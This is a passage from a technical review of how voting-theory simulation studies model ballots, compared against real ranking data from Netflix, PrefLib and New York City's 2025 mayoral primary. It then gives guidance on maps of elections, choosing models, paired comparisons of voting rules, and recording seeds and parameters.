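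This produced 14.0 million elections with three films and 11.4 million with four. Mattei and colleagues measured their distance from IC and from two more flexible models. Under the dual culture, each ranking is as likely as its reverse. Under the uniform culture, the two rankings of three films with the same favourite are equally likely. The table gives the range of average distances across ten separate samples of films:

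| Elections | IC | Dual culture | Uniform culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three films | 0.29–0.34 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Four films | 0.22–0.30 | 0.18–0.24 | 0.10–0.12 |

The distances from IC are far too large to be due to chance. The other two models include IC as a special case and are fitted to each election, so they could not have matched the ballots worse than IC did. But with three films, these two models have the same number of free parameters, so the comparison between them is fair. That comparison shows that voters with the same favourite split fairly evenly between the other two films as their second choice.

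A single set of probabilities for all elections also fits poorly. For each sample, Mattei and colleagues relabelled the films so that ABC was always the most common ranking, and then fitted one probability to each of the six rankings. The average distance was still 0.26 to 0.31, because the elections differ too much from one another.

They also generated IAC elections with three candidates and report an average distance of 0.23 from IC, which would make IAC elections less uneven than the Netflix ones. However, the correct average is about 0.33. A program gets the lower value if it draws six numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and divides each by their sum, which makes very uneven elections too rare. Properly drawn IAC elections are about as uneven as the Netflix ones, but they lack the Netflix elections' even split among voters with the same favourite. By symmetry, IAC elections are equally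 far from the dual and uniform cultures on average.

Fewer than 0.05% of the three-film elections had single-peaked profiles. This is strong evidence against an exact one-dimensional model but weaker evidence against an approximate one, since a single unusual ballot among 600 can stop a profile from being single-peaked. Plassmann and Tideman ignore the case of three candidates on a line because, in nearly all of their data, every candidate comes last on some ballots.

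The voting rules picked the same winner more often in the Netflix elections than in most simulations. Plurality, Borda and instant-runoff voting (IRV) each elected the Condorcet winner in about 95% of the elections that had one. Plurality's rate is close to that in the fitted spatial model and far above the 79% under IC with three candidates.

The elections provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because an average film appears in about 2,400 of the three-film elections and the same users vote in many of them. A film with an unusual audience therefore affects thousands of results.

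### Two paradoxes in simulated and real elections

In a 2016 study, Brandt and colleagues examined two paradoxes of voting rules that always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one: the election of a Condorcet loser, and a change of winner when losing candidates drop out. They used exact calculations, simulations, and real rankings from 314 PrefLib elections and about 11 million Netflix elections.

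Both paradoxes require an election without a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner still beats everyone left after others drop out. The cycle counts of Mattei and colleagues therefore limit how often either can occur in the four-film elections. Cycles among the leading three films occurred in at most 0.14% of them, and cycles among all four in another 0.05%. Ignoring ties, a Condorcet loser can win only in the first case. These limits can be set beside the simulated and theoretical rates for four candidates:

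| Paradox | Source | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MaxiMin elects the Condorcet loser | Highest rate under any simulated culture (three voters) | 2.2% |
| | Large electorate, one of the cultures | 0.06% |
| | Netflix | at most 0.14% |
| Winner changes when losers drop out | Large electorate, IC | at most 17.6% |
| | Netflix | at most 0.19% |

The Netflix data support the conclusion that MaxiMin rarely elects a Condorcet loser. The second paradox looked much more serious under several cultures, but it occurs mostly in simulated elections without a Condorcet winner, and such cases are rare in the Netflix data.

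Brandt and colleagues used their theoretical analysis to choose a worst-case dispersion parameter for the Mallows model. A high rate at that setting shows that the model can produce such rates but not that it typically does, so a lower rate in real elections should not count as a failed prediction.

The PrefLib sample comes from more varied sources than the Netflix one, but its 314 elections are too few to measure rare events. Even if a paradox never occurred among them, its true rate could still be around 1%.

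### Collections of real rankings

Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh founded PrefLib in 2013. Boehmer and Schaar (2023) report in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data* that it later held 701 elections in 36 data sets. Only 165 of these elections, from eight sources, had at least ten candidates and not too many ties, so researchers had little data to test models for many candidates.

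Boehmer and Schaar added 7,582 elections in 25 data sets. Besides the football, Spotify and cycling data, the data sets include tennis and boxing rankings, Formula 1 races, and cities, countries and universities ranked by various indicators. Few of these are votes in the usual sense. In the city data, for instance, a "voter" is one of twelve measures of quality of life. Boehmer and Schaar argue that such data are still relevant, because people also use voting rules to combine the results of competitions or the recommendations of software.

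Around half of the data sets are time-based, meaning that each vote is a ranking from a different week, day, lap or race. A tennis player's world ranking this week depends partly on the same results as last week's, so consecutive votes are similar. On a map that places elections by their positionwise distance, the tennis, boxing and football rankings are fairly close to unanimity. A Mallows model with a small φ may match that level of agreement, but it doesn't reproduce the dependence between rankings because it draws each vote independently.

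To compare elections of different sizes, Boehmer and Schaar drew 500 smaller elections from each data set, each with 15 candidates and 30 votes. They drew the votes with replacement, so the same ranking can appear several times. All 500 city elections come from the same 12 rankings and contain about 11 of them on average. The repeated votes in these elections therefore come partly from the sampling and are not evidence that an urn model would fit.

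### One primary election with a million ballots

*Can Statistical Models Capture Mamdani's Success?* (Pearce, Lipman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on political ballots with many candidates. In New York City's 2025 Democratic mayoral primary, voters could rank up to five of 11 declared candidates. Zohran Mamdani, a progressive, defeated the more centrist Andrew Cuomo in the final round of IRV. The progressive candidates had encouraged their supporters to rank the other progressives and leave Cuomo out.

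Of 1,071,081 voters, 47% ranked five candidates. If all rankings of five were equally likely, each would appear on about nine ballots, but 75,274 voters ranked Mamdani, Brad Lander, Adrienne Adams, Zellnor Myrie and Michael Blake in that order. Almost 47% of all voters ranked both Mamdani and Lander, but under 11% ranked both Mamdani and Cuomo.

Pearce and colleagues first fitted a model with a single central ranking. They designed it so that the most likely central ranking is always the reverse of the order in which IRV eliminates candidates, much as the Mallows model leads to the Kemeny ranking. Among ballots that rank the overall winner, Mamdani, first, the model makes all those of the same length equally probable, so it can't reflect his alliance with Lander. Among voters who put Mamdani first, about 266,000 more ranked Lander second than the model predicts.

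They also fitted two models that give each candidate a positive number called a worth. In the Plackett-Luce model, a voter picks a first choice with probability proportional to worth, then picks each later choice the same way from the remaining candidates. If A, B and C have worths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the ranking ABC has probability 0.6 × 0.3/0.4 = 45%. The Benter model raises the worths to a power between 0 and 1 that can differ for each position, so lower choices can be more random. With a power of 1 for first place and 0.5 for second, the probability of ABC falls to 38%.

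A mixture of three Benter models fitted the ballots well on all three checks: first places, second places among Mamdani's voters, and the order of every pair of candidates. The largest error in any candidate's number of first places was 3.8%, for Mamdani. The first group, 40% of voters, strongly favours Cuomo. The second, 33%, prefers Mamdani and then Lander, while the third, 27%, divides its support more evenly between those two. The mixture has 44 parameters, compared with 64,471 possible ballots. More groups gave a better BIC, but Pearce and colleagues chose three for simplicity.

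The study criticises the Mallows model because it makes all rankings at the same swap distance from the central one equally likely. Voters usually have firm views about the leading candidates and may order the minor ones almost at random, so a swap at the top of the ballot should be less likely than one at the bottom. However, the study did not fit a Mallows model, so it does not show how well a mixture of several Mallows models would match real ballots.

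A good fit to one election does not provide a culture for simulating others. New ballots drawn from the fitted mixture would only reproduce this primary, with the same candidates and the same three groups. A general model would also need to describe how the worths and group sizes vary between elections, as the fitted spatial model does for three candidates.

### What completing the ballots removes

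Most models generate complete rankings, but in the New York primary 22% of voters ranked only one candidate. Dropping these ballots would change the electorate, because they make up 36% of all ballots that include Cuomo but only 7% of those that include Mamdani.

The alternative is to fill in the missing candidates, at random or by copying other voters' preferences. Boehmer and Schaar object that this invents opinions. Instead, they delete voters and candidates until every remaining voter ranks every remaining candidate, which preserves each voter's order of those candidates. Before this step, the Formula 1 season data have 71 elections with 44 drivers on average. Afterwards, only 42 elections still have at least 15 drivers, and these average 22. The remaining drivers are those who took part most regularly, and they may be closer in strength than the original field.

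Voters in the Netflix elections are selected in a similar way. Mattei and colleagues excluded users who gave two of the films the same rating, and they acknowledge that this may explain why so many elections have a Condorcet winner. Users also chose which films to watch, so people who expected to dislike a film are probably under-represented among its voters.

Real ballots may also be strategic. Mattei and colleagues consider film ratings unusually sincere, because honest ratings lead to better recommendations. Voters in an election have other motives, which depend on the voting rule. Using the fitted spatial model with 100 voters, Plassmann and Tideman found that in 20% of elections under Borda and 31% under Bucklin, some group could get a better result by naming only its favourite. This never happened under IRV. A model fitted to ballots from IRV elections may therefore incorrectly predict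 how the same people would vote under Borda. And if some of the ballots are already strategic, treating them as sincere preferences in a simulation will give the wrong rate of successful manipulation.

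## How simulation studies choose models and check their results

No model reproduces every feature of real ballots, so a simulation study should show that its conclusion holds under different models. Many studies do not attempt this. Of the 130 papers on rankings that Boehmer and colleagues surveyed, 21 (16.2%) used only impartial culture (IC).

### What published studies use

Boehmer and colleagues searched all the papers from their three conferences for words about elections and experiments, and then checked the matches by hand. The IJCAI conference of 2023, for example, had 846 papers, of which 41 passed the search and seven belonged in the survey. Boehmer and colleagues have since added papers from 2024:

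| | Up to 2023 | Including 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 163 | 179 |
| Papers on rankings | 130 | 140 |
| Used IC | 54.6% | 55% |
| Used the Mallows model | 28.5% | 30% |
| Used a Euclidean model | 20% | 23.6% |
| Used an urn model | 15.3% | 15.7% |
| Used IC alone | 16.2% | 15.7% |
| Used real rankings alone | 13.8% | 14.3% |

The percentages are shares of the papers on rankings, and many papers used several sources. Only Euclidean models became noticeably more common, rising from 25 papers to 33. The survey's website, *Guide to Experiments in COMSOC*, lists the papers and lets readers filter them by culture, year and election size. The survey leaves out political science and economics journals, so its figures cover only research in computational social choice.

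Szufa and colleagues suspect that many researchers choose their sources by intuition or copy earlier papers on similar topics. One group of experiments in the survey supports this. In these experiments, at most 50 voters rank a larger number of candidates, and the aim is usually to recover a correct order, as when judges rank grant applications. The Mallows model suits this task because it has a central ranking to recover, while IC has no correct order to find. Yet these experiments rarely used the Mallows model and used IC even more often than the others did.

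### How a map of elections works

A map of elections is a plot in which each point is a whole profile and similar profiles lie close together. It shows which kinds of profile a study covers and which it misses. Szufa, Faliszewski and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Drawing a Map of Elections in the Space of Statistical Cultures*. It has three steps:

1. Generate profiles from many cultures. The main map in the later, longer paper by Szufa and colleagues has 480 profiles, each with 100 voters and 100 candidates. The Mallows and urn models supply 80 each, and 16 other models supply 20 each.
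2. Measure the distance between every two profiles.
3. Place the profiles on a plane so that the distances between points match the measured distances as closely as possible.

The distance must not depend on the names of voters and candidates, because a voter in one simulated election has no counterpart in another. The most precise choice is the isomorphic swap distance. It is the smallest total swap distance between paired votes, over all ways of pairing the candidates and voters of one profile with those of the other. For example, the profile ABC, ABC, CBA is at distance zero from the profile ZXY, YXZ, YXZ, because renaming Y, X and Z as A, B and C and reordering the voters makes the two identical.

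Finding the best pairing is computationally hard. A map of profiles with only ten candidates and 50 voters took several weeks on a computing cluster. Larger maps therefore use the positionwise distance, which compares how often candidates appear in each position, and a desktop computer can produce such a map in a few hours. On a varied set of 340 profiles, the positionwise distance had a correlation of 0.745 with the distance based on the best pairing.

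For the third step, Szufa and colleagues use an algorithm that treats the points as if springs connected them. Each spring's resting length is the measured distance between its two profiles, and the algorithm moves the points to minimize the strain on the springs. The fit is never perfect, but on the main map the plotted and measured distances have a correlation of 0.98.

### Identity, uniformity, antagonism and stratification

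Four extreme profiles serve as reference points:

- In the identity profile, all voters have the same ranking.
- In the uniformity profile, every possible ranking appears equally often.
- In the antagonism profile, half of the voters have one ranking and half have its reverse.
- In the stratification profile, all voters prefer one half of the candidates to the other half, but every order within each half is equally common.

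Identity and uniformity are as far apart as two profiles can be. If that distance counts as 1, the positionwise distances between the four approach these values as the number of candidates grows:

| | Uniformity | Antagonism | Stratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Uniformity | | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Antagonism | | | 0.81 |

The values are already close to these limits with about a dozen candidates. With ten candidates, half of the voters in an antagonism profile put candidate i in place i and the other half put it in place 11 − i. Moving the second half's votes to place i, for every candidate, takes 25 units of work in total. The same calculation for uniformity gives 33, so the normalized distance between identity and antagonism is 25/33, or 0.76.

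### Where simulated and real profiles fall

IC profiles occupy a small area next to uniformity. Mallows profiles form a path from identity to uniformity, and drawing norm-φ, the normalised dispersion, uniformly at random spreads them evenly along it. Urn profiles form a separate path between the same two points. Szufa and colleagues spread these out by drawing the contagion parameter α from a gamma distribution with shape 0.8 and scale 1, which puts about half of them closer to uniformity than to identity.

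Euclidean profiles form a large separate group when the voters and candidates are drawn from a square, a cube or a hypercube with up to 20 dimensions. One-dimensional Euclidean profiles lie outside this group, mixed with single-peaked profiles from Conitzer's method. Single-peaked profiles from Walsh's method are close to some of the Mallows profiles. Euclidean profiles with voters and candidates on a circle or a sphere are close to impartial culture (IC) profiles.

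Many real profiles fall in the same area as those from the high-dimensional cubes. Hardly any are near antagonism, where two equal camps have opposite rankings, although some cultures produce such profiles easily. A study that relies on antagonistic profiles therefore tests a situation that is rare in existing collections of real rankings.

### A picture of the votes within one profile

A companion plot, which Boehmer and colleagues call a microscope, shows a single profile. Each disc represents a ranking, its size shows how many voters cast that ranking, and the distances between discs reflect the swap distances between rankings. An IC profile has no visible structure. A Mallows profile with a low norm-φ appears as a dense cloud around the central ranking, and a mixture of two opposed Mallows models appears as two clouds. An urn profile has a few large discs far apart.

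The survey recommends looking at such a plot whenever a study generates data from a new source. The plot can also expose programming errors. If someone enters an urn parameter on the wrong scale, it may show a few huge discs where the researcher expected many small ones.

### What the map loses

Profiles with very different votes can share a point on the map. In an IC profile and in one from voters and candidates on a circle, each candidate takes every position about equally often, so the positionwise distance between the two profiles is small. But on a circle, a voter's favourite candidates are always neighbours, so at most 2,560 of the 3.6 million rankings of ten candidates can occur. The isomorphic swap distance would separate the two kinds of profile, but it takes too long to compute for large elections.

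Even the isomorphic swap distance does not show whether two profiles will have the same winner. It gives a swap at the bottom of a ballot the same weight as a swap at the top, whereas plurality ignores everything below first place. In *Nearly Group-Separable Elections*, Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026) changed profiles as little as possible to give them one of two structures. In the "caterpillar" structure, the candidates have a fixed order. Every voter puts the first candidate in that order at the top or bottom of the ballot, the next at the top or bottom of the remaining places, and so on. The "balanced" structure splits the candidates into two halves, each half into two quarters and so on, and each voter chooses which part of each split to rank higher. Giving profiles the caterpillar structure tended to take fewer swaps but was often more likely to change the winner.

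The cube models in the standard map draw voters and candidates uniformly from the same cube, so the relative dispersion is always 1. A researcher who took every Euclidean setting from the map would also miss how badly instant-runoff voting (IRV) does when candidates are closely spaced. Szufa and colleagues acknowledge that other distributions of the points deserve study.

### Maps of truncated ballots and elections of different sizes

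Early maps required complete rankings and the same number of candidates and voters in every profile. Real elections rarely meet these conditions, so researchers had to fill in missing preferences, delete candidates and sample the votes. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* removes the need for this preparation.

The paper first proves that no distance for profiles of different sizes can meet all the ideal requirements. Such a distance would equal the isomorphic swap distance whenever the sizes match. It would also put all identity profiles at distance zero from each other, whatever their size, and do the same for antagonism and for uniformity. The same impossibility holds for extensions of the positionwise distance.

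The paper therefore offers two compromises. One extends the positionwise distance by copying the candidates until both profiles have the same number of them. This version treats a voter's unranked candidates as equally likely to take any of the remaining places. The other, called DAP, describes each profile by three numbers that measure its diversity, agreement and polarisation.

Agreement is the average size of the head-to-head margins, as a share of the voters. (If the share of voters who leave both candidates unranked is larger than the margin, that share counts instead.) The other two numbers depend on how well a few votes can represent the rest. Choose i of the profile's votes as representatives, and add up the swap distances from every vote to its nearest representative. Let Kᵢ be the smallest total that any choice achieves. With n voters and M pairs of candidates,

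diversity = 2(K₁ + K₂ + K₃ + K₄ + K₅)/(5nM)

polarisation = 2(K₁ − K₂)/(nM)

Polarisation is high when a second representative greatly improves the fit, as when voters form two camps. In the 21-voter profile where plurality, Borda and Coombs elect three different winners, the best single representative is CBDA, with K₁ = 41. Two representatives, ACBD and BDCA, reduce the total distance to 15, and three reduce it to 3. Since nM = 21 × 6 = 126, the polarisation is 0.41 and the diversity is 0.19. The agreement is 0.35.

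| Profile | Diversity | Agreement | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Antagonism | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniformity, many candidates | close to 1 | 0 | close to 0 |
| The 21-voter profile | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The DAP distance between two profiles is the straight-line distance between their three numbers. The 21-voter profile is 0.68 from antagonism and 0.79 from identity.

In tests with 16 candidates, shortening the ballots moved most kinds of profile by less than 5% of the largest distance on the map, as long as voters still ranked at least half the candidates. IC profiles moved by up to 15% and antagonism profiles by up to 30%. When each candidate had a 50% chance of being missing from each ballot, which imitates drivers dropping out of races, both distances failed because all the profiles ended up near each other, whatever their source.

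With DAP, the paper maps unprocessed profiles from PrefLib with between 3 and about 2,600 candidates. Most of them lie among three groups of simulated profiles:

- Euclidean profiles with two to ten dimensions
- Mallows profiles with norm-φ between 0.2 and 0.7
- urn profiles with α between 0.2 and 0.5

These ranges are a useful starting point, but they come from all kinds of rankings, including sports results. The norm-φ that best fits an earlier collection of political elections is 0.75, just above the range, so a study of politics should also include higher values. The map also has an area that contains many real profiles but none generated by the tested cultures.

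The result for the urn model contradicts earlier papers, which argued that the model does not produce realistic profiles. The new evidence is suggestive at best, because two profiles can match on diversity, agreement and polarisation and still differ in other ways. A match on these three measures does not show that real voters form unrelated clusters of identical rankings.

DAP can also mislead when there are few candidates. With three candidates, the formulas give a uniformity profile a diversity of only 0.42 and a polarisation of 0.56, although it contains no camps. This may be why some of the Netflix elections, which have three or four films, are among the few PrefLib profiles that lean slightly towards antagonism.

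### Three strategies for choosing models

Boehmer and colleagues do not consider any culture objectively the best. They describe three reasonable strategies.

Simulation studies benefit from covering as many kinds of profile as possible, including unrealistic ones, which can reveal behaviour that would otherwise be hard to find. Szufa and colleagues measured how long a standard solver takes to find the winner under the Dodgson rule, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps to become the Condorcet winner. The time was about the same for every culture except two. One was much faster, and the other, the caterpillar structure, was much slower. Researchers who tested only IC, Mallows and Euclidean profiles would have concluded that the solver's running time hardly depends on the votes.

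A simulation study can imitate a particular kind of real profile. A study of city elections, for example, would choose models and parameters that generate profiles resembling ballots from such elections.

For simulations that should be **realistic without being tied to a particular application**, the survey recommends the area of the map between identity, uniformity and Euclidean profiles with at least two dimensions. Suitable models are the Mallows model with norm-φ, the urn model with a fairly low α, and Euclidean models such as the five-dimensional cube. The survey also recommends using real rankings, with IC for comparison.

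The right strategy depends on the claim. A researcher who claims that one rule always does better than another needs to test a wide range of cultures, since a single culture with the opposite result refutes the claim. For a claim about how often a failure happens in national elections, it matters most that the simulated ballots resemble those from real national elections, and testing a wide range of cultures helps little.

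### A design for comparing two rules

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether IRV or the Borda rule elects the Condorcet winner more often. The study could use these cultures:

| Culture | What varies | Values |
|---|---|---|
| IC | nothing | |
| Mallows | norm-φ | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Urn | α | 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Euclidean, two dimensions | relative dispersion | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| Euclidean, five dimensions | relative dispersion | 0.5, 1, 2 |

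This makes 14 versions. Running each one with 3, 5, 7 and 10 candidates, and with 101 and 1,001 voters, gives 14 × 4 × 2 = 112 settings. At 10,000 profiles per setting, the program generates 1.12 million profiles.

Each choice avoids a problem from an earlier study. The numbers of candidates and voters both vary because each can change the gap between IRV and Borda. An odd number of voters prevents head-to-head ties, and norm-φ keeps Mallows profiles comparable when the number of candidates changes.

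In the Euclidean models, the program can draw the candidates once, with the same spread as the voters, and then multiply their positions by 0.5, 1 and 2 to get three elections with the same voters. Any difference in the results then comes from the candidates' spread, because nothing else changes.

Some settings cannot reveal differences between the rules. In a Mallows electorate with 1,001 voters and a norm-φ of 0.2, both rules will elect the Condorcet winner almost every time. Equal scores there do not show that the rules are equally good in closer elections.

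**Compare the rules on the same profiles.** The program should apply both rules to each profile and count how often only one of them succeeds. Suppose that, among 10,000 profiles with a Condorcet winner, the counts are:

| | Borda succeeds | Borda fails |
|---|---|---|
| IRV succeeds | 8,600 | 300 |
| IRV fails | 100 | 1,000 |

IRV scores 89% and Borda 87%. If b is the share of profiles in which only IRV succeeds and c the share in which only Borda does, the difference is b − c, and its standard error is

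√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / N )

With b = 0.03, c = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the standard error of the difference is 0.20 percentage points. If each rule had its own 10,000 profiles, it would be 0.46 points, and the study would need more than five times as many profiles to reach the same precision. The paired design also produces a list of the 400 profiles on which only one rule succeeds, and the researcher can look at some of them to find out why.

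If the rules were equally good everywhere, about five or six of 112 comparisons would still show a difference of more than two standard errors by chance. A difference that grows steadily as the relative dispersion falls is more convincing than an isolated one. If the order of the rules changes between a relative dispersion of 1 and 0.5, the researcher can add values in between to find where.

Researchers can run the same comparison on real rankings from PrefLib. They should report a separate result for each collection, because a thousand film elections would outweigh a dozen political ones in a pooled result. They can also compare simple features of the real and simulated profiles, such as the leading candidate's share of first places and how often there is a Condorcet winner. If the real ballots rank only some of the candidates, some of the simulated ones should too, because truncation can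 change which candidate is the Condorcet winner.

Simulations can test whether a result depends on its assumptions. Earlier work had shown that a uniformly random vote is on average closer to the caterpillar structure than to a single-peaked one, but the argument assumed that votes are independent. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore measured other kinds of profile, including those from the map of elections, and found that many are also close to the caterpillar structure.

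### How an average can hide a reversal

Reporting one average over all models would undo much of this work. In the following invented example, the figures are the Condorcet efficiencies of two rules, X and Y:

| Culture | Rule X | Rule Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC | 90% | 80% | X leads by 10 |
| Mallows | 96% | 92% | X leads by 4 |
| Urn | 90% | 84% | X leads by 6 |
| Euclidean | 64% | 84% | Y leads by 20 |
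| Average | 85% | 85% | none |

The choice between X and Y matters under every culture, though the difference does not show in the averages. The better rule depends on whether the voters and candidates have positions in a space.

The average also depends on how many versions of each model the researcher includes, even when the voting rules stay the same. Adding a second Euclidean version with the same results as the first gives X 80.8% and Y 84.8%, so Y appears better. Leaving out the Euclidean model gives X 92% and Y 85.3%, so X appears better.

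Published averages have this problem too. For example, half of the distributions behind Caiata and colleagues' average violation rates are Euclidean. A weighted average would make sense if the weights reflected how often each kind of electorate occurs, but nobody knows those frequencies.

Drawing a parameter at random for each profile also produces an average. The program should save the value for each profile so that the researcher can later check whether the result differs between low and high values.

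### Software, seeds and parameters

The Python package prefsampling contains samplers for all the models in the design. pref_voting calls these samplers through a single function, `generate_profile`. For example, `generate_profile(10, 101, probmodel="mallows", phi=0.5, normalise_phi=True)` draws a profile of ten candidates and 101 voters with a norm-φ of 0.5. Without `normalise_phi=True`, the same call uses φ = 0.5, which corresponds to a norm-φ of only 0.32. Mapof is a library for maps. Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2026) used it in *Query-Based Committee Selection* to compare ways of questioning voters under different cultures.

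The parameter scale behind a named preset can be unclear. The pref_voting documentation defines α on the normalised scale in one place, but elsewhere describes the preset "URN-0.3" as α = 0.3 × m!, which is on the older scale. It describes "URN-10" only as α = 10, which could be on either scale. With three candidates, the second voter repeats the first voter's ranking 69% of the time if the urn gains ten copies, and 92% of the time if α is 10 on the normalised scale, so a few thousand simulated two-voter profiles are enough to tell which scale the preset uses. Another option draws rel-φ, the older version of norm-φ, uniformly between 0 and 1, although IC is already at 0.5 on that scale.

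Other researchers can repeat a simulation only if they know its settings. Boehmer and colleagues could not always find these details in the papers they searched. A minimal record, as their database shows, contains the culture, its parameters, the numbers of candidates and voters, and the number of profiles. Even the entry for the 2020 study by Szufa and colleagues lacks the number of profiles in nine of its 17 rows.

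That entry also shows why exact parameter values matter. It lists ten values of φ for Mallows profiles with 100 candidates, from 0.001 to 0.999. On the normalised scale, seven of the ten are below 0.12, so most of these profiles were nearly unanimous. Readers can work this out only because the entry gives both the φ values and the number of candidates.

A full record also includes the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. With the same seed, code and software versions, the program draws the same profiles again. A new version of a package may produce different profiles from the same seed, so it is safer to save the version numbers too, and the profiles themselves if they are not too large. Rerunning the whole study with a different seed is an easy further check, since any conclusion that changes was within the sampling error.
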